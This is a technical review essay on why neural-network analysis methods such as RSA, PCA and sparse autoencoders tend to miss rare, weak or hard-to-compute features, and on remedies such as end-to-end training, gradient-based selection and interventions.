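Neuroscientists use RSA and regression to find which artificial network best resembles a brain region. If the networks' activity mostly reflects easy or common features, which almost any training would produce, very different networks will get similar scores. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the choice of architecture makes surprisingly little difference to the scores. If brains have similar biases, a model could also account for most of the variance in a recording and still miss the most complex signals. It is an open question whether brains have these biases, since they probably learn by different rules and have to save energy, which might change them.

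The usual benchmark for these scores is a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do given the noise in the data. In a simulation by Nili and colleagues, the model that had generated the data reached the ceiling but did not get a perfect score because of the added noise. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by testing how well one person's brain activity predicts another's. This treats every difference between people as noise. But two people might compute the same thing with incompatible codes, which would lower the ceiling.

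Suppose the two networks in the XOR example are the subjects of an experiment. The correlation between them, 0.14, would be the ceiling. A model that outputs only X and Y scores 0.61 with either subject, far above the ceiling, even though it doesn't compute XOR as both subjects do. Lampinen and colleagues found the same thing in their trained networks. Networks that had learned several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than the hard-feature networks matched each other, but they could not do the hard tasks. A model that reaches such a ceiling has therefore captured what the subjects' activity has in common, but this may not include everything the subjects compute.

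### Is "bias" the right word?

Lampinen and colleagues argue that the bias lies in the inferences people draw, and this fits the errors above. An analyst who sees two clusters and concludes that the network computes only one feature is wrong, whether or not there is a good reason for the network to represent the other feature faintly. The criticism holds even if, as one could again object, the two features really do differ and PCA and RSA measure the difference correctly, because it is about treating variance as a measure of importance.

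The strength of a feature does affect later learning. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the activations of their finished networks, which Bakhtiari later tested too. The classifiers relied on the easy and hard features about equally when both were weak predictors of the label, but came to favour the easy one as both became more reliable. Linear and nonlinear classifiers gave similar results.

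A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and reads a feature with amplitude a. Gradient descent changes the feature's weight at a rate proportional to a, and the classifier multiplies that weight by a to compute its output, so the feature's influence initially grows at a rate proportional to a². With variances of 50% and 5%, the easy feature's influence grows ten times as fast. If both features are reliable, the easy one soon removes most of the errors, and few remain to drive learning of the hard one. If both are unreliable, many errors remain, and the hard feature's influence has time to catch up.

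Variance is therefore useful for predicting what a later learner will learn from a network's activations, even though it is a poor guide to what the network already computes. Something similar may happen in animals. Lampinen and colleagues cite evidence that the primary visual cortex represents horizontal and vertical lines more strongly than other orientations, and that such biases can skew an animal's performance on visual tasks it learns later.

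## Rare and weak features in sparse autoencoders

Researchers train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct a layer's activations, so a feature that accounts for little of the variation in those activations has little effect on training. The standard objective ignores how the model uses a feature, although some newer autoencoders also use the model's output. A sparse autoencoder still seems better suited than PCA to finding weak features, because it can have far more latents than the layer has dimensions, and their directions need not be perpendicular. A latent that is active on one input in a million also adds no error or penalty on the other inputs.

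### What a latent is worth

Write φ for a layer's activations on one input. The autoencoder rebuilds them as

φ̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of latent i, with length 1, zᵢ is the latent's activity, which cannot be negative, and b is a constant vector. Training minimizes the average over inputs of

‖φ − φ̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, scaled by λ, penalizes total activity, so most latents stay at zero on any one input. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) used this objective to study Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

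Suppose that a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, and that its presence adds a vector of length a to the activations, in a direction that nothing else uses. Without a latent for this direction, every input with the feature adds a² to the error. A latent with activity z reduces the error to (a − z)² but costs λz. The total is smallest when z = a − λ/2, where it equals λa − λ²/4. The latent therefore saves a² − λa + λ²/4, or (a − λ/2)², on each input with the feature, and its average gain over all inputs is

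gain = p(a − λ/2)² if a > λ/2, and 0 otherwise

The table applies this formula, with λ = 0.2, to three features invented for illustration.

| Feature | p | a | Gain with b fixed | Gain if b can adjust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and strong | 0.5 | 1 | 0.405 | 0.16 |
| Common and weak | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| Rare and strong | 0.01 | 1 | 0.0081 | 0.0080 |

With b fixed, a latent for the common strong feature reduces the loss 20 times as much as one for the common weak feature and 50 times as much as one for the rare strong feature. The weak feature has 9% of the strong one's variance but yields only 5% of its reduction in loss, because the penalty removes a larger share of a weak signal. The latent's activity is 0.9 for an amplitude of 1, but only 0.2 for an amplitude of 0.3.

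A weak feature, with an amplitude of 0.1 or less, would get no latent, however common it was and however many latents were available. But there is always some gain from giving a latent to a rare strong feature, so it goes without one only if latents are scarce or the training data contain too few examples of it.

The last column of the table accounts for the autoencoder also learning b, which can cover the average contribution of a common feature without any latent. The gain then becomes p(1 − p)(a − λ/(2(1 − p)))², if the expression in the outer brackets is positive. This hardly changes the gain of the rare feature, but it lowers the gains of the common ones enough that the rare strong feature now has a larger gain than the common weak one. The order of those two therefore depends on details of the model, while the common strong feature still has a far larger gain than either.

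The formula also assumes that each feature has a direction to itself and a fixed amplitude, and that its latent is active exactly when the feature is present. Superposition violates the first assumption. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) finds in a theoretical analysis that the more a feature interferes with others, the more the autoencoder shrinks its value, and that some features vanish from the result altogether.

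Training also does not always reach the best solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, ran 200 fits on synthetic data to find out when autoencoders merge features that occur together. Merging is known to be optimal in a simple case with two features, but none of the fits merged any features or recovered the full set. The autoencoders reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions were far from the true ones, and about ten times too many latents were active.

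Newer designs change or remove the penalty. If the penalty is a fixed λ for each active latent, whatever its activity, the gain for an isolated feature is p(a² − λ). This penalty no longer shrinks the latent's activity, but the autoencoder still doesn't represent features with a² below λ. A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and keeps only the k most active latents on each input, so a latent for a weak feature contributes nothing whenever k others are more active.

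### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made synthetic activations from known features, so that they could compare each learned dictionary with a complete list. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them, on average, for each input. They then trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 latents, as many as there were features, and a target of 20 active at a time.

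Every feature was equally common in one version of the data, while in the other, prevalence ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in language. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the equally common features but only 43% of those with unequal prevalence, and it missed the rare ones. This is the clearest evidence that a sparse autoencoder can miss features because they are rare, since the dictionary size and the distribution of feature strengths were the same in both versions.

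The other three designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features when prevalence varied, and nearly all of those were among the most common. Rarity cannot be the only reason they failed, because they also recovered almost none when every feature was equally common. BatchTopK, one of the three, found 3 out of 3,200 in that case.

All four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance in the data where some features were more common than others. Under the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, so an autoencoder can explain much of the variance while missing most of the features.

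In language models, explained variance can be even less informative. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports a dictionary that explained 99.96% of the total variance but failed to explain a third of the variance outside one dominant direction.

Other common scores are no better at detecting missing features. Using activations from real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at random values or kept close to random starting points. The restricted versions scored 0.87 on latent interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did about as well at sparse probing and at editing the model's answers. A dictionary can therefore do well on these tests without finding the model's own features.

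### London boroughs and chemical elements

The best-known evidence of gaps in a large model's dictionary comes from Templeton and colleagues. They trained three autoencoders on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each explained at least 65% of the variance, with fewer than 300 latents active on an average token (a word or piece of a word). Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Dead latents made up 2% of the smallest dictionary and 65% of the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million live latents.

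Templeton and colleagues checked whether a dictionary covered a concept by giving Sonnet a prompt that named the concept and taking the five most active latents on the last token. Sonnet then wrote an explanation of what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether any explanation described the concept specifically. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

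The search could have overlooked a borough's latent if five others were more active, so it shares some of the bias towards strong signals. The model's ability to list the boroughs also does not prove that this layer computes a separate feature for each one. A missing latent therefore shows that the dictionary does not cover everything Sonnet knows, but it is only indirect evidence that the dictionary misses features the layer computes.

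Whether a concept has a latent depends more systematically on how often the concept occurs. Templeton and colleagues tested between 100 and 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They estimated each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. Elements mentioned often in that text almost always had latents, while rarely mentioned ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

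We would expect roughly this if the autoencoder learned latents for the most common concepts first. Under Zipf's law, a common pattern in language, the frequency of the nth most common item is proportional to 1/n, so doubling the number of live latents would halve the frequency of the rarest concept covered. Templeton and colleagues mention this explanation but call it speculative.

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah, one of the paper's authors, estimated how many features the dictionary might be missing. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but the model also knew about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood contains at least a hundred such places, the full list of features for the city would be at least a hundred times as long. Olah compared these rare features to dark matter and thought they might be the vast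 majority of all features, though each is less important because it seldom occurs. The estimate assumes that the model has a separate feature for each place it knows about.

### Rare in which data?

Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's chance of getting a latent depends on its frequency in Sonnet's training data or in the autoencoder's, because the two sets of text were very similar. A rare concept may lack a latent because the autoencoder saw too few examples of it, or because Sonnet itself represents the concept weakly, as the small perceptrons did with their rare features. More training data for the autoencoder would fix the first problem but would not strengthen the feature in Sonnet.

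An experiment in the September 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* partly separates these explanations. Researchers searched for latents specific to biological weapons but found few, even in the 34-million-latent dictionary. The closest latents concerned dangerous or illegal items more broadly. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the autoencoder's training data, without changing Sonnet. In the new dictionary, the latents that best predicted harmful prompts were much more specific to biological weapons.

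The information was therefore available in Sonnet's activations, and at least part of this gap came from the autoencoder's training data. The experiment was preliminary and limited to one topic, and its report describes a few notable latents without measuring coverage. The remedy also requires researchers to know which topic to add, so it cannot uncover a feature that nobody suspects.

### When several latents share a concept

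A dictionary may represent a concept through a combination of latents even if no single latent corresponds to it. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City. If the boroughs without their own latents are represented this way, the dictionary contains information about them even though they don't appear in its list of labels.

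In the July 2024 updates, Anthropic researchers used Claude to find passages about a given concept and checked how often the corresponding latent was active. The latents did not respond to everything their labels suggested. The researchers found some evidence that several latents represent a broad topic together, but they were unsure whether this fully explained the missing responses.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) compared single latents with small groups of them in vision models. It used bird photographs that people had labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and photographs of everyday scenes with labelled objects. A striped belly might correspond to two latents, one for stripes and one for the belly. Groups of up to three latents matched the labels better than the best single latent did, but much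 worse than linear probes trained on the same activations.

Sharing therefore explained some of the apparent gaps, but these groups still missed information that linear probes could recover. The dictionaries had at most 4,096 latents, so the shortfall may be a different size in dictionaries with millions. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained on labels.

### Latents spent on curved features

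Enlarging a dictionary can add latents for new concepts, but it can also split concepts the dictionary already covered into finer ones. Templeton and colleagues found that a single San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes, which had no counterpart near the San Francisco latent in the smallest one.

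Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, examine how this division of capacity might work. Their model treats training as the problem of sharing N latents among the features. If each latent serves one feature and the features lie in perpendicular subspaces, the average loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is the prevalence of feature i, nᵢ is the number of latents it gets, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss that remains on inputs where it is present.

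A feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength needs only one latent. If all features are like this and equally strong, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most common features. Growing the dictionary then adds features in order of frequency, which is roughly what Templeton and colleagues observed.

Other features take a range of values that lie along a curve or surface, called a feature manifold. Days of the week, for example, can form a circle in the activations. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points around a circle and found that adding latents could keep lowering the loss slightly, with each latent covering a shorter arc. They call this tiling. Tiling a common feature could keep using up latents that would otherwise represent rare features.

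To work out how many features such an autoencoder finds, they assume that the ith most common feature has a prevalence proportional to i^−(1+α) and that n latents reduce a feature's loss to n^−β. A large α means that prevalence falls steeply from common features to rare ones. A small β means that extra latents keep reducing the loss slightly even after many have been added.

At the best allocation, one more latent must lower the total loss by the same amount whichever feature gets it, or moving a latent would help. This requires pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) to be equal for all the features that have latents, so

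nᵢ ∝ i^−(1+α)/(1+β)

When β is below α, the exponent is steeper than −1, and the most common features take a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary is. The rarest feature covered is the one for which nᵢ has fallen to about 1, so the number of features found is

D(N) ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7. A dictionary with ten times as many latents would learn only about five times as many features, and the number of features learned per latent would keep falling as the dictionary grew. When β is above α, the number of features learned instead grows in proportion to the number of latents.

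A single curved feature can cause the problem. Michaud and colleagues simulated a dictionary in which the loss on the most common feature fell gradually as it received more latents, while every other feature needed only one latent. With β well below α, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents went to the curved feature, because each lowered the average loss more than a latent for the next rare feature would have.

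### Do real dictionaries behave this way?

Michaud and colleagues' strongest evidence suggests that real autoencoders do not behave like the simulation, and the researchers do not claim otherwise. The extended tiling happened when every point on the manifold was the same distance from zero, as on the surface of a sphere. When the distance also varied, as it would if a feature could be present with different intensities, extra latents stopped helping beyond about two per dimension. The researchers consider varying intensity more realistic.

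The values of α and β in real models are also unknown. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 for hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions. To estimate α, they ranked the latents in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they were active. On a logarithmic plot, frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, from which they estimated α to be about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1 + α), so these slopes imply a negative α, which is outside the range the model covers and doesn't support the troubling case. The frequencies of latents also need not match those of the underlying features.

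Michaud and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of tiling. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many would point in nearly the same direction. They found few such latents in Gemma Scope. In an image classifier, a larger fraction of latents had a close neighbour, but these could have been duplicates.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that concepts such as days, years, colours and temperatures formed smooth, low-dimensional shapes, or manifolds, in the activations of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Moving the activations along these shapes changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shapes affected what the model did.

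Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same layer and counted how many latents each needed to reconstruct a manifold. A compact dictionary would need only about as many latents as there are dimensions in the subspace containing the manifold. But reconstruction kept improving well beyond that number, because the autoencoders spread each manifold over many partly redundant latents. They call this spreading dilution. For the manifold of calendar years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, and so were active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

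Dilution confirms that curved concepts use more latents than they need, at least in this layer. The effect is much smaller than in the simulation, where one feature took 97% of the dictionary. Bhalla and colleagues did not test whether the extra latents left fewer for rare features, so the effect on coverage remains a prediction. Their results suggest another reason why a list of latents can look incomplete, which is that it may have no single latent for the whole concept of a year.

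### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary recovered a definite set of features, retraining the autoencoder from different starting weights should produce much the same dictionary. Song, Muhamed and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M in *Position* (2025). They paired each latent from one run with a latent from another and measured the similarity of their directions, where 1 means the directions lie along the same line. The average similarity was about 0.80 for TopK autoencoders, but similarity depended strongly on how often a latent was active.

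| Times active per million tokens | Number of latents | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Song and colleagues reproduced this pattern with synthetic data and attributed it to how an autoencoder distributes its latents. In one test, they divided 800 known features into ten groups of unequal prevalence and trained an autoencoder with only 80 latents. The number of latents matched to a group rose roughly as the 1.4th power of its prevalence, so a group ten times as common as another would get about 25 times as many latents. The autoencoder also recovered features from the common groups more accurately.

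However, two runs can disagree without either being wrong. When Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder twice as many latents as there were features, matches with the true features averaged 0.95, but matches between runs averaged only 0.77. The extra latents meant that the same feature could have different but similarly good matches in different runs. Curved features create a related ambiguity because, as Bhalla and colleagues point out, they can be divided among latents in many equally valid ways.

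*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents that seldom reappear across training runs have weaker effects on reconstruction and on the model's predictions, and tend to respond to uncommon surface patterns in text. The individual latents change from run to run, but they fall within subspaces that recur. A rare latent that appears in only one run may therefore be one of several possible descriptions of something the model consistently represents.

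Besides frequency, a dominant direction in a model's activations can also cause instability. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in models with one such direction, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents. Each run had reconstructed the dominant direction from a different combination of latents. Handling that direction separately raised the share of the top 50 that matched from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

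More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. At 5 million tokens, reconstruction was already fairly close to the reference, but for one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of latents strictly matched it. At 50 million, 29% did. An analyst who stopped training once the reconstruction looked good would have a list of features that more data would still change.

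Comparing dictionaries from different runs only covers latents that at least one run has found. If every run misses the same rare feature, the comparison won't reveal the omission.

### What is left in the reconstruction error

Missing features may also be in an autoencoder's error, the part of the activations it fails to rebuild. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this error in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict the error from the original activations, and called the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

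A linear map could predict about half of the error, though this varied from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. This suggests that autoencoders largely fail to learn some subspaces of the activations. The failures also seem systematic, since larger autoencoders made their biggest errors mostly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

In the middle layers, the linear error shrank as the dictionaries grew, while the nonlinear error stayed about the same at a given level of sparsity. Engels and colleagues infer that the additional features larger dictionaries learn are mainly in the linear error. They tested this by training a new autoencoder on each type of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences fit their explanation but are modest.

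The nonlinear error still affects the model's predictions. Putting either part of the error back into the activations improved predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. If the nonlinear error does stay constant as the number of latents grows, a dictionary could remain inaccurate even after it covers every feature an autoencoder can learn.

"Nonlinear" here describes how the error relates to the activations. Hard features such as parity can be linearly readable in a late layer, so if an autoencoder missed one, the missing part would probably be in the linear error. Persistent nonlinear error is therefore not evidence that autoencoders miss hard features.

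The size of the error is also a poor measure of how many rare features are missing. A million features that each occur once in a billion tokens would together appear about once in every thousand tokens, so leaving out all of them would barely change the average error.

### Missing rare features and missing hard ones

The synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues directly shows that autoencoders can miss rare features, because the full list of features was known. For a large model, the strongest evidence is the relation between frequency and coverage in Claude 3 Sonnet, where rare concepts often lack their own latents, though combinations of latents may still represent them. The experiment with added text shows that the autoencoder's training data can cause these gaps even when the model has the relevant information. The comparisons between runs concern the reliability of rare latents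 more than the absence of rare features.

None of these studies shows an autoencoder missing a hard feature in a large model. The boroughs, elements and animals differ in how often text mentions them, and nobody measured how much computation Sonnet needs to recognize each one. Autoencoders may well miss some hard features too, but their tendency to miss rarely mentioned concepts is not evidence of this.

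The gain formula suggests how a feature's difficulty could affect whether it gets a latent. In the simplified layer used earlier, the two values of the easy feature are 1.41 apart, and those of the parity are 0.45 apart. Both features are present half the time. If b can adjust and λ is 0.2, the gain from a latent is about 0.37 for the easy feature and 0.015 for the parity, a ratio of 24 to 1. If λ is between 0.45 and 1.41, the easy feature gets a latent and the parity gets none, even though the network computes both perfectly and the parity is not rare. If λ is below 0.45 and there are enough latents, representing both features improves the autoencoder's objective.

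To test whether dictionaries recover easy features more often than difficult ones in a language model, researchers would need pairs of features that differ in difficulty but match in prevalence, accuracy and role. Prevalence must match because difficult features may also be rarer in ordinary text. A word is easy to detect and may occur in thousands of documents, while a subtle logical error is harder to detect and probably rarer. If a dictionary lacked a latent for the error, either difficulty or rarity could be the reason.

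## Finding features by their effects and by the weights

A standard sparse autoencoder learns only from a layer's activations. In January 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, argued in an online post that such methods are likely to find features of the activations rather than features of the model. Features of the activations describe how the activations vary, whether or not later layers use that variation, while features of the model are what its computations work with. Lampinen's comment about easy and difficult features was a reply to this post.

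### Four problems and a toy network

Activations can contain structure from the data that the model doesn't use. Suppose a model's inputs are pairs of numbers that always lie on a curve. Its activations will also trace a curve, even if the model processes the two numbers independently, and a researcher might mistake that curve for something the model has learned.

A dictionary may also divide up the activations differently from the model. For example, an autoencoder might cover a curve with 500 latents while later layers use only 100 directions, which are spaced more closely where precision matters to the output.

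The sparsity penalty can cause a similar mismatch. If the inputs are red or blue squares and circles, later layers may use colour and shape separately, so two features are active on every input. An autoencoder with one latent for each of the four combinations needs only one active latent per input, so training favours the combinations.

The last problem is that a computation leaves by-products in the activations. The Apollo researchers describe a network that passes a number x through ten rectifier units and adds up their activations h, with weights w, to approximate x². The output depends only on the component of h along w, but the activations alone don't single out that direction. A commenter who tried the example found two dominant principal components. If the units have no constant terms, unit i computes max(0, vᵢx), so the activations are a multiple of one fixed pattern when x is positive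 and of another when x is negative. Both patterns depend on the incoming weights v, not on w.

Gradients do reveal the direction, because the output is y = w · h and its gradient with respect to h is w on every input. The gradient of any loss calculated from y is a multiple of w, so applying PCA to the gradients of the loss gives w as the only component, as another reply pointed out. In this network we could also find w by looking at the output weights, so the Apollo researchers imagine a layer of 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions, each using ten neurons. The functions have to share neurons, and we couldn't tell from any single row of weights which directions matter.

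Apollo's argument is mainly about reporting structure that the model doesn't use, whereas representation bias leads researchers to omit features that the model does use. Both are reasons to look at what the model does with its activations.

### Replies to the argument

One commenter thought a different level of detail could be useful, because a researcher who has latents for "red square" and "red circle" can add up their effects to get the effect of red. The Apollo researchers answered that the same defence would work for individual neurons, which describe the activations perfectly and can be combined into any feature. The purpose of a decomposition is to find the combinations that the model uses.

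Another reply was that the coloured shapes show a problem with sparsity, not with studying one layer at a time. Training an autoencoder for sparsity also doesn't always favour combinations. If each of two groups has k active features, separate latents require 2k active latents and combinations require k². Combinations are therefore sparser when k is 1, and separate latents are sparser when k is 3 or more. The Apollo researchers agreed that autoencoders can learn separate features. They objected that sparsity determines which version an autoencoder learns, even though the model may use the less sparse one.

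Another objection is that studying weights instead of activations still requires data to give the results a meaning. Someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates A from B and still not know whether the classifier is safe, because that depends on what A and B are. The Apollo researchers accepted that their examples do not prove that decomposing activations must fail.

### What interventions can confirm

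Researchers can check whether a model uses a candidate feature by changing it and observing the output, as Lampinen and colleagues did with difference vectors. This excludes structure that the model ignores, but researchers need a candidate first. They usually choose what to intervene on with regression, PCA or clustering, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, so features that these methods miss don't get tested.

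Choosing latents by how selectively they respond has a similar weakness. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to". Some latents responded strongly to one name. Removing one of them reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7 units, from an average of about 3.7, but the model was still right on 98% of prompts after fifteen were removed at once. More selective latents tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). This is a small study of one task, but it shows that a clear label is a poor guide to a latent's importance.

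Interventions can also miss causes that researchers do test. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses the example of Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks if one rock is removed, and testing one rock at a time finds no cause. The same could happen in a network if either of two units alone can drive a third to its maximum.

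In preemption, one cause prevents another from having its effect. If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first, Billy's does nothing, but it would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Similarly, some language models have backup attention heads that take over when another head fails. An experimenter will discover the backup only after switching off the main head.

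Testing combinations would solve both problems, but there are too many to test. The largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary has about 12 million live latents, which form about 72 trillion pairs. Mueller recommends using varied data, searching step by step, and activating components that are normally off as well as removing active ones. Mueller also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that causes in these models more often add up, so each has some measurable effect.

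Lampinen and colleagues cite preemption to support a slightly different warning, that a strong intervention can hide other contributions. Suppose an answer depends on the sign of a sum to which one feature contributes 2 and another contributes 1. Setting the first contribution to −10 flips the answer with or without the second, so an experimenter might conclude that only the first matters. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about experiments on refusals. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, those activations can affect refusal under the tested conditions, but they may not be the model's only mechanism for it.

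Looking only for features that affect the final output can also miss the steps that build a feature. An earlier study traced how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list and found a latent for "the next item" with no apparent source. Mueller repeated the analysis with that latent's activity as the target instead of the model's output, and found earlier latents for particular numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

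### Replacing a model's activations with brain data

Researchers can also use effects to compare two systems. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) fitted a linear map from brain recordings to one layer of VGG-16, an image classifier. For new images, they replaced that layer's activations with the ones the map predicted from the brain data and ran the rest of the network. If the layer and the brain region correspond, the network should still recognize the object.

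In two sets of human brain scans and one set of macaque recordings, Sexton and Love found that every visual region worked best with the later layers. Earlier comparisons based on shared variance had matched early visual areas with early layers and late areas with late layers. Even the primary visual cortex, where most activity reflects simple properties of the image, carried some information about the type of object. The macaque recordings suggest that this information reaches early areas through feedback from later ones. A signal that accounts for little of a region's variance can therefore be the part that matters for recognition.

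Replacement also gives the right result for the three small networks on which representational similarity analysis was misleading. One network computes XOR from the units "X and not Y" and "Y and not X". When these units are predicted from the other XOR network, which uses OR and NOT AND, the best linear prediction for each is half the value of XOR, so the two add up to XOR and the output is always correct. When they are predicted from the network that only outputs X and Y, the best linear predictions are ¼ + ½(X − Y) and ¼ + ½(Y − X). These add up to ½ for every input, so the output carries no information about XOR.

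The test covers only the task that the receiving network performs. It shows that the network can use the information in the recordings, but it doesn't show that the brain uses that information.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

End-to-end sparse autoencoders bring the model's output into the search itself. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, insert the autoencoder's reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and minimize

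D(y, ŷ) + λ Σ zᵢ

Here y is the model's original output probabilities, ŷ is its output probabilities when it runs on the reconstruction, and D = Σ y ln(y/ŷ) measures the difference between them. The penalty on the latents' activity is the usual one, but the reconstruction no longer has to match the activations.

They tested this on a middle layer of GPT-2 small. The table compares three autoencoders that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts. The third is also trained to match the activations of later layers.

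| Training | Active latents per token | Live latents | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, matching later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Neither a larger dictionary nor twice as much data closed the gap for the standard autoencoder. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long. The purely end-to-end version also changed the activations of later layers considerably, so the model may have computed its answers in a different way. Matching the activations of later layers largely prevents this, but it brings back a loss that depends on variance, which Braun, Taylor and colleagues warn may favour less important features.

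The network with one easy bit and one parity shows why the new loss should help with weak features. For a standard autoencoder, leaving out the easy feature adds ten times as much error as leaving out the parity. But if the network is almost certain of both answers, losing either feature reduces it to guessing on one output, which adds the same ln 2, or about 0.69, to D. The penalty is also lower for the parity, because restoring it takes an activity of 0.45 in the simplified layer, compared with 1.41 for the easy feature.

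This change helps much less with rare features, because training minimizes the average of D over all inputs. If a feature is present on one token in a million and leaving it out adds 0.69 to D on that token, the average rises by 0.00000069. If a minor feature is present on half of all tokens and leaving it out adds only 0.01 each time, the average rises by 0.005, about 7,000 times as much. Leaving out the rare feature would have to add 5,000 to D on each token where it appears to have the same effect on the average.

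With enough latents, a rare feature could still get one, as in a standard autoencoder, but the training data must include the feature. Braun, Taylor and colleagues used about 410 million tokens, so a feature that occurs once in 100 million tokens would have appeared about four times. They define a feature as functionally important if it helps to explain the network's behaviour on the training distribution, so a feature that has a very large effect on only a handful of inputs counts as unimportant.

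Their results show that standard autoencoders use latents for patterns with little effect. The results don't show that the end-to-end versions recovered weak features the standard ones had missed, since a dictionary could also be more efficient because it leaves out useless latents.

### Gradients

Estimating effects from gradients takes less compute. *Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) aims to correct the neglect of features with small activations but large effects. It modifies a TopK autoencoder so that the choice of active latents also depends on gradients. At the same sparsity, the modified autoencoder's reconstructions preserved the model's performance better. Some evidence also suggested that its latents were better for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by adjusting its activations.

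The simplified layer shows why combining activity with gradients makes sense. If the network is equally confident about both features, the weight that reads the parity must be 3.2 times as large as the one that reads the easy feature, to make up for the parity's smaller amplitude. The easy feature therefore ranks higher by activity and the parity ranks higher by gradient, each by a factor of 3.2. The product of activity and gradient, which estimates how much the output would change without the feature, is equal for both.

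This estimate holds only for small changes. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) notes that when an attention head already puts nearly all its weight on one token, gradients understate the effect of removing what caused this. The autoencoder still learns from an average over ordinary data, so gradients do little to help it learn rare features.

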